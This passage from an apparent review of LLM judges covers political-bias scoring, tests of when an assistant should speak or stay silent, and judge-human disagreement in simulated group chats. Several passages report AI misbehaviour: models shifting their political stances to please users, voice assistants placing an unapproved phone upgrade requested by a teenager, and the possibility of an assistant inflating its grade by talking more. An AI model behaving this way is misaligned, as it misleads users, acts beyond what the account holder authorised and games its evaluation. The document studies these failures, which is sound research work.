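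Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found a similar shift with news articles. The models often classified neutral articles as left-leaning. They were also poor at identifying the extremes, correctly identifying 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content.

A judge may also have to choose between two sides that it should treat as equal. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested five models on questions, drawn from ten datasets, that people disagree on or that have no known answer, from moral dilemmas to whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. They first asked each model whether it agreed, disagreed or found the matter debatable. Then another copy of the model wrote an argument of up to 100 words for each side, and the model either scored each argument from 0 to 10 or compared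 the two, with a tie allowed. A tie or two equal scores counted as neutral.

A model that writes balanced answers is not necessarily a balanced judge. All five models were less neutral when comparing the arguments than when answering the question themselves. When they scored the arguments separately, they became less neutral on controversial questions, matters of taste and open scientific questions, but more neutral when the ambiguity lay in the wording of a text.

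Choosing a winner doesn't prove that a judge favors a political side. The instructions covered helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, and one argument may have been better. Radharapu and colleagues found that the judges considered the quality of the reasoning and often declared a tie when both arguments were well made. A judge that tends to avoid ties would also pick winners without preferring either position. A debate experiment provides somewhat better evidence of a fixed tendency to call or avoid ties, because each judge's rate of ties hardly changed when different models wrote the arguments.

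The wording of the task also affects the result. In early trials, GPT-4o rarely chose a neutral position unless the prompt offered one. When the arguments were cut to a single word, such as "yes" or "no", it gave both sides very low scores, which made it appear extremely neutral. Similarly, in the launch discussion, a judge could score "April" and "May" equally because neither contains an argument, then prefer one month once Ana and Ben explain their reasons.

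*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison between model judges and people. The study tested whether 13 models change their political stance to suit the user, a form of sycophancy. Three model judges scored each answer from −10 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right), and three volunteers from the researchers' laboratory rated 100 of the answers on a seven-point scale. The judges' average scores correlated with the volunteers' average ratings at 0.626.

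The correlation is moderate, and the sample was deliberately hard. The answers came from the condition in which the user stated both an identity and an opinion, where the judges agreed least with one another. The study does not report how much the volunteers agreed with one another, so it is unclear how much better a judge could have done.

The correlation also can't show whether the panel knows where the middle is. Adding the same number to every score leaves a correlation unchanged:

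$$\operatorname{corr}(\text{judge} + c,\ \text{human}) = \operatorname{corr}(\text{judge},\ \text{human}).$$

A panel that placed every answer three points too far left would still score 0.626. Fu and colleagues therefore rely on how much a model's score changes when the user reveals something, and they assume that any bias in the judges stays roughly constant.

Their judges also flagged four kinds of bias, adapted from OpenAI's axes, and answers to neutral prompts again scored above zero. When the models commented on a news item about energy without knowing anything about the user, the judges flagged biased framing in 71–93% of the answers, depending on the model. The prompt asked for an opinion, which may explain some of this. Changes in the rates are more informative than the rates themselves. Across all topics, the share of answers that treated one side as the only defensible one rose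 from 18% to 38% when the user stated an opinion.

### Users' perception as the yardstick

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall instead have users decide whether an answer is slanted. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. They compared anonymised answers in pairs, so a company's reputation could not directly influence their judgments.

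Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. One question was whether the US should keep the death penalty. An Alibaba model argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and users saw its answer as left-leaning. A Google model instructed to be neutral gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that states remain divided.

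The argument for this measure is that an assistant has to earn the trust of its users, who don't see the developer's rubric. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* reports that after OpenAI responded to the study, the researchers replied that they measured how users perceive the models' default slant, not the companies' motives.

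This does not necessarily contradict the low scores that OpenAI later reported. OpenAI's scale measures how much bias an answer contains, not its direction. A model whose answers all lean slightly left could score as well as one whose answers lean slightly left or right equally often, but users would be more likely to notice a consistent slant. The two tests also used different prompts, and the GPT-5 models came out after the survey.

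Rankings by perceived slant and by judged slant also differ. People rated xAI's Grok models as the second most left-leaning and found DeepSeek's indistinguishable from neutral on average. In PoliticsBench, Grok was the only model with an average to the right of zero, and DeepSeek's average was among the furthest left. The model versions and tasks differed, and role-play pushes a model to take a stance, so neither ranking refutes the other. But a developer comparing the two models would get opposite impressions of which is closer to neutral.

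The main objection to using perception is that it varies by party. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in seven, and the slant Republicans saw was stronger. Suppose Republicans place an answer 4 points left of centre and Democrats place it 1 point left. With equal numbers of each, the average is 2.5 points left. If the developer changes the answer so that both groups place it 2.5 points further right, the average becomes zero. But Republicans still see the answer as 1.5 points too far left, and Democrats now see it as 1.5 points too far right. With a different mix of raters, the change needed to bring the average to zero would also be different.

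Party differences don't explain the whole result. Republicans and Democrats both saw a left-leaning slant on 18 questions, so changing the mix of the two groups would alter the size of the perceived slant on those questions but not its direction. Perception is most useful as evidence when the groups agree on the direction, and least useful for choosing the exact midpoint between groups that disagree.

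Hall acknowledges that perceived neutrality differs from accuracy. Users may see a correct answer as biased or a false balance as fair. A neutral tone can also influence them. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, the answers used words such as "complex" and "balance" more often, and users trusted them more. This may reflect better coverage of both sides, but an empty answer can use the same words. Hall also said in 2025 that AI could not yet predict users' perceptions accurately, so an LLM judge could not replace the survey, which is too expensive to run regularly.

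### Testing the judge for a lean

One way to test whether a judge favours someone is to hide who the answer is about. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) did this in *Poli-Bias*, a study of international conflicts. They gave seven models legal scenarios in which one country attacks another, then swapped the countries. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored from 0 to 15 how differently each model treated the two versions.

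To test whether country names affected the judge's scores, the researchers removed the names from a subset of the prompts and answers and had the judge score that subset again. Agreement between the masked and unmasked scores was 0.97, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.99 when the judge repeated the scoring with the names visible. The names therefore had little effect.

This doesn't show that the scores were right. On 50 pairs, the judge agreed with two human annotators at a weighted kappa of 0.50, while the annotators agreed with each other at 0.75. Half of the pairs were chosen to be difficult, and on the other half, chosen at random, the figures were 0.69 and 0.81.

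Masking also works only when the possible bias depends on a name. A developer could replace Ana and Ben with "Person 1" and "Person 2" to check whether a judge favours one of them. But hiding the names won't help if the judge prefers cautious plans to ambitious ones, because it still has to read the arguments for April and May. A judge assessing whether an answer about abortion is politically neutral has the same problem.

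Another approach is to use judges with different leanings. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had Grok, Claude, Mistral and DeepSeek models rate articles about 1,394 politicians in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, xAI's encyclopedia, which Grok writes. DeepSeek rated 86.9% of the articles neutral and Claude only 25%, so the measured amount of bias depended heavily on the judge. Yet all four judges found more bias in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia. Grok found the smallest difference, which could be a sign of self-preference.

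The prompt defined neutrality in detail, following Wikipedia's principle. When the researchers removed the definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs of articles, 86% of the ratings stayed the same. They take this as evidence that the wording did not unfairly favour Wikipedia. It also suggests that the judges largely applied their own standards of neutrality, which would help explain why their ratings differed so much even though they were given the same definition.

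A panel with varied leanings is therefore useful for comparisons, since a result that holds across judges is less likely to reflect one model's political leaning. Averaging the judges' scores is a less reliable way to find the centre, because it only cancels errors that point in opposite directions, and in PoliticsBench all three judges placed the balanced answer to the left.

A more direct remedy for the missing zero point is to test the judge on cases where it should find nothing. Abboud and colleagues reworded the opening sentence of a prompt without changing the countries, and the judge still found differences between the answers. They also tested fictional countries and countries without recent conflicts, about which the models should have few political associations. The scores for these controls provide a baseline for the scores on real conflicts.

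Qwen3.5-122B and GPT-OSS-20B differ much more in bias once the baseline is subtracted. On countries in conflict or tension, Qwen scored 4.96 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 4.53. But GPT-OSS-20B scored 3.75 on the controls, so the countries involved added only 0.78 points to its score, compared with 2.11 for Qwen. Most of GPT-OSS-20B's score came from general inconsistency, while Qwen's treatment depended much more on which countries were involved. OpenAI could provide a similar baseline by publishing its reference answers' scores next to its models' scores, separately for each axis and kind of prompt.

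## Judging when an assistant should stay silent

A judge of neutrality or grounding can read the assistant's answer, but a judge of silence has only the surrounding conversation. Whether the assistant should have spoken depends on what it would have said, which the judge can't see. Suppose Ana asks Ben about the test results and he hasn't answered after a minute. A link to the test schedule might help, but a summary of the discussion would get in the way. The judge will call the silence a missed intervention if it assumes the assistant would have posted the link, but will approve of the silence if it assumes the summary.

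A plain transcript also doesn't show how long the assistant waited, since its message appears between Ana's question and Ben's answer whether the wait was twelve seconds or two minutes. A judge that reads the whole transcript also sees the outcome, so silence looks wise if Ben answers ten seconds later and neglectful if he never does, even though the assistant had the same information in both cases. Liu, Kuo and colleagues prevented this hindsight by hiding later messages from their judge, but such a judge has to predict what will happen next, just as the assistant did.

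Many researchers therefore fix the right decision before the test and use a judge only for what the assistant says when it speaks.

### Cutting the conversation before anyone asks

MSI-Bench, a September 2026 test of voice assistants by Xiong and colleagues, uses shortened recordings in which the right decision is always to stay silent. Each full scene has two or three speakers and ends with a request to the assistant. For the restraint test, the researchers stop the recording at an earlier line, while the people are still talking to each other. Nobody has asked the assistant for anything yet, so any response is premature. The judge therefore doesn't have to decide whether the assistant should have spoken. It grades the content of answers to the full scenes, one requirement at a time.

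The table shows results for some of the 15 configurations (models at particular settings) in English.

| Configuration | Full scenes with every requirement met | Premature responses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.8% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT Realtime 2.1, highest reasoning setting | 58.3% | 28.1% |
| GPT Audio 1.5 | 49.5% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 34.0% | 92.2% |
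| Gemma 4-12B | 22.6% | 85.9% |
| Gemma 4-12B with thinking | 19.8% | 66.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 16.1% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 1.6% | 5.7% |

Xiong and colleagues found that the rate of premature responses does not track capability, and conclude that the ability to stay silent when appropriate is largely separate from the ability to answer well. Gemini 3.5 Flash came second for content but responded prematurely 1.7 times as often as GPT Realtime 2.1, which scored lower for content. With thinking enabled, Gemma was more restrained but slightly worse at answering. The contrast is sharper in Mandarin, where Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored almost the same for content (52.8% and 50.2%), but Pro responded prematurely in 32.5% of cases and Flash in 74.9%.

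The full results support a weaker conclusion. Models that score higher on content are usually more restrained too. Without Qwen2-Audio-7B, the other 14 configurations rank in nearly the same order on both measures, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. But the exceptions are large, so a developer choosing between two good models can't infer one score from the other. The test uses about 190 cut recordings per language, so each rate has a margin of error of up to 7 points, and the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT Realtime 2.1 in English may be noise.

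Qwen2-Audio-7B had the lowest rate of premature responses, 5.7%, because it rarely answered at all, even when someone asked it to. The restraint test alone can't detect this problem because it includes only moments when silence is right, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

In a second test of restraint, the researchers play an unrelated remark while the assistant is answering, and the assistant should carry on. This test requires the judge because the finished answer has to meet the original rubric. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 86.5% of these cases and Qwen3-Omni passed 43.6%.

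Cutting the conversation makes silence correct only if the assistant should wait to be addressed before it speaks. That rule suits an assistant like the one in the family kitchen, which must keep a birthday present secret. But Ana and Ben might want their assistant to remind them, unasked, that registration for the trade fair closes tomorrow, and under this rule the reminder would be an error.

To check the judge, 11 annotators labelled whether answers met individual requirements. The judge agreed with them 82.6% of the time (kappa 0.63), and they agreed with one another 79.3% of the time (kappa 0.56). The annotators could see the evidence the judge had given for its verdicts, which may have raised both agreement rates. They graded only the content of answers, not whether silence was right where the recordings stopped, so the kappa of 0.63 is not evidence that the judge could recognise when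 an assistant should stay silent.

### The opposite error

*When2Speak* includes moments for speech as well as moments for silence, so it can detect an assistant that is too quiet. The dataset contains 216,799 decisions from 16,000 text conversations with two to six human speakers. At each turn, a label says whether the assistant should speak, and the paper defines a rate for each kind of error:

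$$\text{False Interruption Rate} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN}, \qquad \text{Missed Intervention Rate} = \frac{FN}{FN + TP}.$$

$FP$ counts the turns labelled "silence" on which the model spoke, and $TN$ counts those on which it stayed silent. $FN$ counts the turns labelled "speak" on which the model stayed silent, and $TP$ counts those on which it spoke. The first rate is the share of "silence" turns on which the model spoke unnecessarily, and the second is the share of "speak" turns that it missed.

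Four models were fine-tuned to write either the assistant's next message or a silence symbol. They intervened at only 0.6–0.9% of the moments when they should have stayed silent, but they missed 74–79% of the moments when they should have spoken. They would have scored almost perfectly on a test that included only moments for silence.

On the same conversations and labels, the same models missed only about half of the openings when they had to output a single "speak" symbol instead of a message, but their false interruption rate rose to 4–5%. One possible reason is that a model choosing its most probable next word compares silence with each possible first word separately. If silence has a 40% probability and the 60% for speech is split among many first words, the model stays silent even though speech is more probable overall. A model's apparent restraint can therefore depend on the output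 format as well as on how it interprets the conversation.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good decisions, to make one of the fine-tuned models speak more readily. Its missed intervention rate fell from 52.1% to 18.6%, but its false interruption rate rose from 4.4% to 22.7%. Because only about 13% of the test turns call for speech, counts show the effect on a chat more clearly than rates do. The table applies the published rates for Llama 3.1 8B to 1,000 turns, 870 of which call for silence and 130 for speech.

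| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Unneeded messages | Missed openings | Share of its messages that were needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not trained on the dataset | 636 | 17 | 15% |
| Fine-tuned to write the message | 6 | 100 | 83% |
| Fine-tuned to output a "speak" symbol | 38 | 68 | 62% |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 197 | 24 | 35% |

At a false interruption rate of 22.7%, about two in three of the assistant's messages are unneeded, because moments for silence are nearly seven times as common as moments for speech. People in a chat see only the messages, so developers should report this share alongside the two rates. The best version depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Many unneeded messages may be justified to avoid missing a safety warning, but probably not to avoid missing a summary.

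The labels come from GPT-4-turbo, which was told to write conversations in which the assistant makes one to three meaningful interventions. A "missed" opening is therefore a turn where GPT-4-turbo wrote an assistant message and the tested model stayed silent. The paper does not report any human check of these labels. A model that makes the same point one turn later is counted as making two errors, a missed intervention and an unneeded one.

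In 86.2% of the openings, nobody had explicitly addressed the assistant. Under the rule behind MSI-Bench, the assistant would have to stay silent in most of these cases, so the same behaviour could be judged too quiet on one test and too talkative on the other.

### Silence by choice or by inability

An assistant may also stay silent because it can't do anything else. In *INSTRUCT-FD*, Tang, Ma and colleagues (2026) separated restraint from inability by giving six voice systems that can listen and speak at once different instructions for the same conversation. One instruction might be to interrupt when the user states a falsehood, and another to listen silently until the user has finished.

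When users stated a falsehood, Gemini Live always followed the instruction to listen and never followed the instruction to interrupt. A test that used only the first instruction would have made it look perfectly restrained. Across all scenarios, it was only 3.5 percentage points more likely to listen when told to than when given no instruction, so its silence was mostly a default.

The researchers also gave their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the instruction, the expected pattern of turns, and a transcript that marked overlapping speech and the start and end time of every word. With this information, it could catch systems that said the right thing at the wrong time, which a judge of content alone would have passed. For example, when told to encourage a speaker with a brief "mm-hmm", some systems waited until the speaker had finished and then gave a suitable acknowledgement. The judge's verdicts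 matched human labels on 88.9% of 180 judgments.

Eleven people did the same task while listening to the recordings. They chose the expected action in 89.6% of cases, and the instructions changed their behaviour much more than Gemini's. The instruction to listen raised their accuracy by 38.6 points, and the instruction to interrupt raised it by 36.5.

People scored lowest, at 63.7%, on deciding when to say "mm-hmm". Tang and colleagues attribute this partly to the answer key, for which a language model had chosen the expected moments from the complete script, while the participants had to decide as the recording played. Fixing the right decision in advance can therefore keep hindsight out of the judging but introduce it into the labels.

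### Deciding that an intervention was appropriate

An answer key is harder to write for assistants that are meant to join in unprompted. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) does not use one and instead examines what happens after the assistant speaks. It simulates six negotiations on subjects such as a drug contract and the sharing of river water. Claude Sonnet 4 plays the parties, and an AI mediator decides at each turn whether to speak. GPT-4.1 infers each party's position from that party's statements and scores how much each pair agrees, from 0 to 1.

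An intervention counts as effective if agreement on its topic rises faster over the next five turns than over the previous five. A separate measure, response latency, is the time between a sharp drop in agreement and the mediator's next message. GPT-4.1 also scores each message from 1 to 5 on how well it deals with problems such as misunderstandings, negative emotions and faulty reasoning.

These measures do not count correct silences. A mediator that spoke at every opportunity would have the shortest possible latency. The effectiveness measure can also overstate a mediator's effect if the mediator tends to speak just after agreement has dropped, because agreement may recover without its help.

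Comparing the same negotiations with and without a mediator is more informative because it shows what happens when the assistant says nothing throughout. When the parties were competitive, agreement rose by 10.7 points with the more sophisticated of two mediators and by 6.8 without a mediator. When the parties avoided contentious topics, it rose by 13.3 points with that mediator and by 17.5 without one, so the interventions may have done harm. However, each figure averages only 30 conversations, and the comparison can't show which messages the mediator should have left out.

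GPT-4.1's ratings of the messages had almost no correlation (0.01) with their measured effectiveness. Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues suggest that competitive parties reject good advice, and that a good mediator may first have to reveal a hidden disagreement. The effectiveness measure may also be too noisy to detect a relationship. In any case, a judge's high rating for a message is not evidence that sending it helped.

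The researchers checked GPT-4.1's output against human annotators. The annotators accepted 83.5% of the positions it had extracted. When comparing two passages for which showed more agreement, they gave the same answer as GPT-4.1 91% of the time. Their ratings of the mediator's messages fell in the same band (low, medium or high) as GPT-4.1's in 90% of cases. But the annotators did not judge whether the mediator should have spoken.

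Shen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GroupGPT*, had people check some of a model's judgments about when an assistant should speak. Their MUIR dataset contains 2,500 segments of real conversations from nearly 50 group chats. GPT-4o read long stretches of chat and marked where an assistant should step in and why, for example to correct a fact or offer emotional support. Three annotators then corrected the labels of the 500 test segments.

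GPT-4o had access to the messages after each point it marked, while an assistant has only the messages so far. The labels are also imprecise about timing, because a segment calls for speech if GPT-4o marked a point anywhere in its last five messages, and the discussion may have moved on since then.

Shen and colleagues favoured intervention when labelling, because a later component of their system can still hold a message back. This choice strongly affects the scores. Human evaluators matched the labels on whether to speak 86% of the time, but GPT-4o, which had drafted the labels, matched them only 58% of the time. The published scores for random guessing imply that about 64% of the test segments call for speech, assuming the guesses were spread evenly over the six labels. An assistant that always spoke would therefore have beaten GPT-4o. In *When2Speak*, where 13% of turns call for speech,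 the same assistant would be wrong 87% of the time.

The researchers relied on GPT-4 to rate the quality of their own system's messages. It gave 300 of them an average of 4.72 out of 5 for relevance, coherence, fluency and helpfulness. The researchers cite earlier work to support the validity of such ratings, but they did not compare these ones with human ratings. High scores for fluency and coherence also don't show that anyone needed the message.

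*Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, October 2026) came closest to an answer key for when an assistant should speak unprompted, by limiting the task to facts that a document can settle. Its voice assistant reads a document before a meeting and speaks up if the group gets a fact wrong or can't find it. To test the assistant, the researchers generated discussions of 180 research papers and planted 24 events in each. Every event had a correct action and a period in which that action would still be useful.

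Some of the events form matched pairs. In the first version, one speaker misstates a figure and a second speaker builds on it, so Jarvis should correct the error. In the second version, the first speaker corrects the mistake, so Jarvis should stay silent. The launch discussion could include a similar pair. The invitation gives 21 April as the first day of the fair. If Ana says the 25th and Ben starts planning around that date, the assistant should speak, but if Ana corrects herself, it should stay silent. An assistant can't pass both versions by always speaking or never speaking.

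The system's logs record whether Jarvis spoke, so the judge, Claude Sonnet 5, only grades what Jarvis said. The judge receives the paper, the expected answer or correction, and the surrounding conversation. Two annotators checked 100 of Jarvis's contributions and agreed with the judge on more than 95% of them.

Jarvis responded to 90.6% of unanswered questions and 76.9% of uncorrected errors, and it stayed silent in 97% of cases where the group had resolved the matter itself. It failed mostly by staying silent when a question or error called for a response. This happened 335 times, compared with 21 off-target remarks in such cases.

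The logs also record why the system was silent. Sometimes the component that monitors the discussion had seen no problem, and sometimes the system had noticed one but was waiting another turn to see whether it persisted. This remedies what Shergadwala calls counterfactual blindness, because a developer can see whether the system missed the condition for speaking or recognised it and held back.

Jarvis's restraint depended on the components that wait and check whether the group has corrected itself. When Oh and colleagues removed them, Jarvis stayed silent on only 16% of self-corrected errors. But the scripted speakers always corrected themselves two turns after the mistake, so much of the benefit could come from a short fixed delay. Real people correct themselves less predictably, although the researchers report similar results from live meetings.

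The method also can't be extended to every kind of intervention. A judge can check the invitation to see when the fair begins, but it has no document that shows whether Ben needs more time to think.

The table compares how the tests decide when the assistant should speak, and what people checked.

| Test | Basis for the right decision | What a language model judges | What people checked |
|---|---|---|---|
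| MSI-Bench | Whether anyone has addressed the assistant | Content of answers | The judge's verdicts on content |
| *When2Speak* | Where GPT-4-turbo wrote a message | Nothing in the two error rates | Nothing reported |
| ProMediate | How agreement changes around a message | Positions, agreement and quality of messages | Samples of all three |
| MUIR | GPT-4o's labels, corrected by people | Quality of messages | The labels, but not the quality ratings |
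| Jarvis | Whether the group has resolved a planted problem | Content of contributions | The judge's verdicts on content |

MSI-Bench, ProMediate and Jarvis checked their judges against people only on what the assistant said or how the discussion was going. Only MUIR had people review whether the assistant should have spoken, and they did so under a policy that favoured speech. High agreement in the other three tests therefore doesn't justify using the same judges to decide whether an assistant should have stayed silent.

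### What a program can count

Much of non-interruption can be measured without a judge. From timestamps, a program can measure how often an assistant speaks, how long it waits after the last message, and whether it posts twice before anyone replies. In speech, it can also detect whether the assistant talks over someone and how quickly it stops when someone else begins. When Oh and colleagues tested whether Jarvis stops when interrupted, it did so in 51 of 54 trials, after a median of 486 milliseconds.

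A program can check some actions too. In several MSI-Bench scenes, the assistant should not place an order or change an account, and the software checks whether it tried to. In one scene, a teenager asks for a phone upgrade that his mother, the account holder, has neither approved nor refused. In cases like this, open-weight models went ahead 28.6% of the time. The rate was 33.3% when they received a transcript that named each speaker, so mishearing was not the cause.

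If Ana had tagged Ben in her question about the test results, a program could detect that the assistant posted twelve seconds later, before Ben had replied. If the rule gave the tagged person a minute to answer, the program could flag the post as an interruption. People still have to set the time limit, and a fixed limit will sometimes be wrong, for instance if the assistant has just learned that the fair is cancelled.

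Turning counts into error rates requires someone to label the moments when the assistant should have spoken or kept quiet. Timestamps aren't enough for this, because the labeller must judge whether the discussion has stalled, whether the group has settled the point, and whether a message is worth the interruption. A developer can have people make these judgments once, on matched variants of the same conversation. For example, Ben might answer Ana's question in one variant, while in the other both stop writing for ten minutes without resolving it. A program can then count the errors for every new version of the assistant. An LLM judge would grade only the messages the assistant sends, which also limits the harm if the judge prefers long turns to short ones or to silence.

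## Group conversations in which judges and people disagree

A preference for long turns can do more harm when a judge grades a whole group conversation, because people in a casual chat mostly keep their turns short. In *Simple Agents, Biased Judges*, Samanta, Shohan and colleagues (2026) had language models simulate such chats, then asked people and LLM judges which of two chats was better. The judges agreed with one another much more than with people.

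Six models each wrote a chat on each of ten topics, such as hobbies, space exploration or planning a heist. Each chat had up to 12 turns and three characters, all played by the same model. For every turn, the model received the character's persona, the last five messages, and an instruction to reply in at most 20 words and use fillers, pauses and slang where they fit.

Eight graduate students read pairs of chats side by side without knowing which models had written them. They chose which chat was more natural, which was more engaging and which they preferred overall, and could call a tie on each question. Three model judges, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, compared every pair in both orders and gave their reasons before choosing. They were instructed to ignore turn length and to consider a tie when the chats were close.

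The agreement figures cover 319 comparisons. Six models form 15 pairings, so ten topics give only 150 different pairs of chats. The 319 comparisons are probably individual human verdicts, about two per pair.

For overall preference, agreement (kappa) between people and a judge was 0.11 for Llama, 0.14 for GPT-5.2 and 0.18 for Gemini. It was 0.29 between two people and 0.68 between two judges. With 319 comparisons, the three figures for agreement between people and a judge have a margin of error of roughly 0.09, so the judges agreed with people slightly more often than expected by chance.

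Samanta and colleagues argue that the task's ambiguity can't explain the low agreement between people and judges, because people faced the same ambiguity and agreed more with each other. But people didn't agree with each other much either. If they chose each side equally often, a kappa of 0.29 means that two people gave the same verdict about 54% of the time, compared with 46–49% for a person and a judge.

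The high agreement between judges is harder to explain by ambiguity. A kappa of 0.68 between judges that almost never call a tie means they gave the same verdict on about 84% of pairs. If the judges had departed from people's verdicts at random, they would also have disagreed with one another, so they must share a preference that people don't have.

### What ties explain

People called a tie in 21% of comparisons. GPT-5.2 and Gemini never did, and Llama did once. A judge that always picks a winner gets every human tie wrong, so it can match at most 79% of human verdicts. By chance it would match about half of those, or 39.5%. If it were otherwise perfect, its kappa would be

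$$\kappa_{\max} = \frac{0.79 - 0.395}{1 - 0.395} \approx 0.65.$$

Tie aversion therefore lowers the ceiling but leaves it well above 0.18. Most of the shortfall comes from pairs on which people picked a winner. Gemini matched 49.3% of all human verdicts, and all those matches must come from the 79% that weren't ties, so it agreed with people on $0.493 / 0.79 \approx 62\%$ of the pairs with a human winner. The figure was 60% for GPT-5.2 and 58% for Llama, and guessing would give 50%. On MT-Bench, with human ties also excluded, the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested matched people 79–85% of the time.

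The counting rule may also have hidden some ties. When a judge's verdict changed with the order of the chats, a majority vote over three runs could still produce a winner, whereas Zheng and colleagues would have recorded a tie.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) shows that people call more ties when two models are closer in quality. Among the closest pairs, the median tie rate was 21.1%. Dropping those ties makes the models look easier to tell apart than they are.

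Ties can be much more common than that. In *TIDES* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026), 66 people compared how different versions of a model continued real student project meetings. They called a tie in 53–70% of their 1,142 judgments, depending on the versions compared. A judge that never called a tie could match only about 30–47% of these verdicts. When GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the continuations, the two sides' win rates added up to 99–100%, so the models called almost no ties. This is evidence of tie aversion only if the prompt allowed ties. GPT-5.4 preferred the same version as people, but Claude did not.

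People sometimes call a tie even when they find one continuation more coherent than the other. In the *TIDES* comparison with the most ties (69.5%), people gave one version an average of 4.10 out of 5 for coherence and the other 2.78, a gap of 1.32 points. The higher-rated version won only 21.1% of the verdicts, and two ratings can differ by at most four points. If people had rated both sides of every tie equally, the average gap could not have exceeded $0.211 \times 4 \approx 0.84$ points.

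A judge is sometimes right to pick a winner rather than declare a tie. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored responses separately from 0 to 100, then compared them in pairs and could declare a tie. It gave both responses the same score in 3,662 pairs where a reference standard rated one higher. When it compared these pairs directly, it picked a winner in 97.9% of them, with an accuracy of 78.5%.

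According to *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a judge that declares a tie between two versions of the same answer has ignored their presentation, but a judge that declares a tie between answers of clearly different quality has missed the difference.

Tie aversion distorts results most when a judge breaks ties by style. Suppose the assistant in the launch discussion could write either "Ben, any news on the tests?" or a friendlier message that asks the same thing in 30 words. If people consider the two equally good, a judge that picks at random adds noise that averages out over many comparisons, but a judge that always picks the longer message gives the wordier assistant a win each time.

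### The model that all three judges put first

The table shows how often each model's chats won on overall preference.

| Model that wrote the chat | Tokens per turn | People | Llama 3.3 70B as judge | Gemini 3 Flash as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 31.1 | 44% | 86% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24.4 | 44% | 66% | 58% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 23.0 | 46% | 52% | 12% | 42% |
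| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.0 | 46% | 40% | 84% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.9 | 36% | 38% | 36% | 28% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 17.9 | 18% | 18% | 14% | 20% |

GPT-5.1 won all 50 of its comparisons when GPT-5.2 was the judge, but only 22 (44%) when people judged. Ties slightly exaggerate this gap because they count as a win for neither side. The models' win rates averaged 39% with human judges, so GPT-5.1 was still above average and only one win short of first place. People hardly distinguished the top four models.

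Ties can't explain the rest of the gap. If people called ties at the usual rate in its comparisons, GPT-5.1 won 22, tied about 11 and lost about 17. A judge that agreed with people whenever they chose a winner, and counted every tie as a GPT-5.1 win, would give GPT-5.1 a win rate of about 66%. The three judges gave it 86–100%, so they must have picked many GPT-5.1 chats that people thought were worse.

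Self-preference explains only part of this. GPT-5.2 may favour its own family of models, and the Gemini judge gave Gemini 3 Pro a higher win rate than the other judges did. But the Gemini and Llama judges both ranked GPT-5.1 first, and the Llama judge rated Llama's chats about the same as people did.

### One GPT-5.1 speaker in a Llama group

GPT-5.1's chats might have won because they were more coherent as conversations. To test this, Samanta and colleagues replaced one of three Llama speakers with GPT-5.1 and kept the topics and personas the same. They reasoned that mixing two writing styles should make a chat less consistent, so a judge that rewarded consistency should pick the chats with three Llama speakers, while one that rewarded GPT-5.1's style should pick the mixed chats.

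Gemini and GPT-5.2 each preferred the mixed group to the Llama group on all ten topics. Both judges also preferred chats among three GPT-5.1 speakers to the same mixed chats on all ten. People did not share these preferences. They chose the mixed group in 37.5% of comparisons with the Llama group and the Llama group in 33.3%, and called the rest ties. In comparisons between the mixed group and the GPT-5.1 group, they chose each 38.1% of the time.

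Consistent style probably doesn't explain GPT-5.1's success, because the judges rewarded a chat for adding a speaker who wrote differently from the others. This result also shows that a single speaker can change the verdict on a whole conversation.

Samanta and colleagues say that the judges rank chats in precise proportion to the share of GPT-style messages. The experiment has only three levels (zero, one or three GPT-5.1 speakers), which is too few to show that the relationship is proportional, though it does support an ordering. Ten wins out of ten are compatible with a true preference rate of about 70%. Because the two judges usually agree, the second adds less evidence than it seems to. The human percentages are consistent with totals of 24 and 21 verdicts, too few to rule out a modest preference for GPT-5.1 among people.

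The experiment also doesn't separate length from other features of assistant-style writing, such as formality or cautious phrasing, as Samanta and colleagues acknowledge. If each speaker took a third of the turns and wrote at its usual length, adding GPT-5.1 would raise the average turn from about 21 tokens to 24. They could separate these effects by having GPT-5.1 write turns as short as Llama's, or by having Llama write longer ones.

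The people in these chats were simulated, but the result should concern anyone who tests an assistant in group chats. If a judge prefers a conversation because it has more assistant-style speech, an assistant can improve its grade by talking more.

### Shuffled conversations

In a second experiment, Samanta and colleagues shuffled the messages in GPT-5.1's chats, so that answers could come before their questions. The judges then compared these shuffled chats with intact ones by Qwen on the same topics. Gemini and GPT-5.2 both preferred the shuffled chat on all ten topics.

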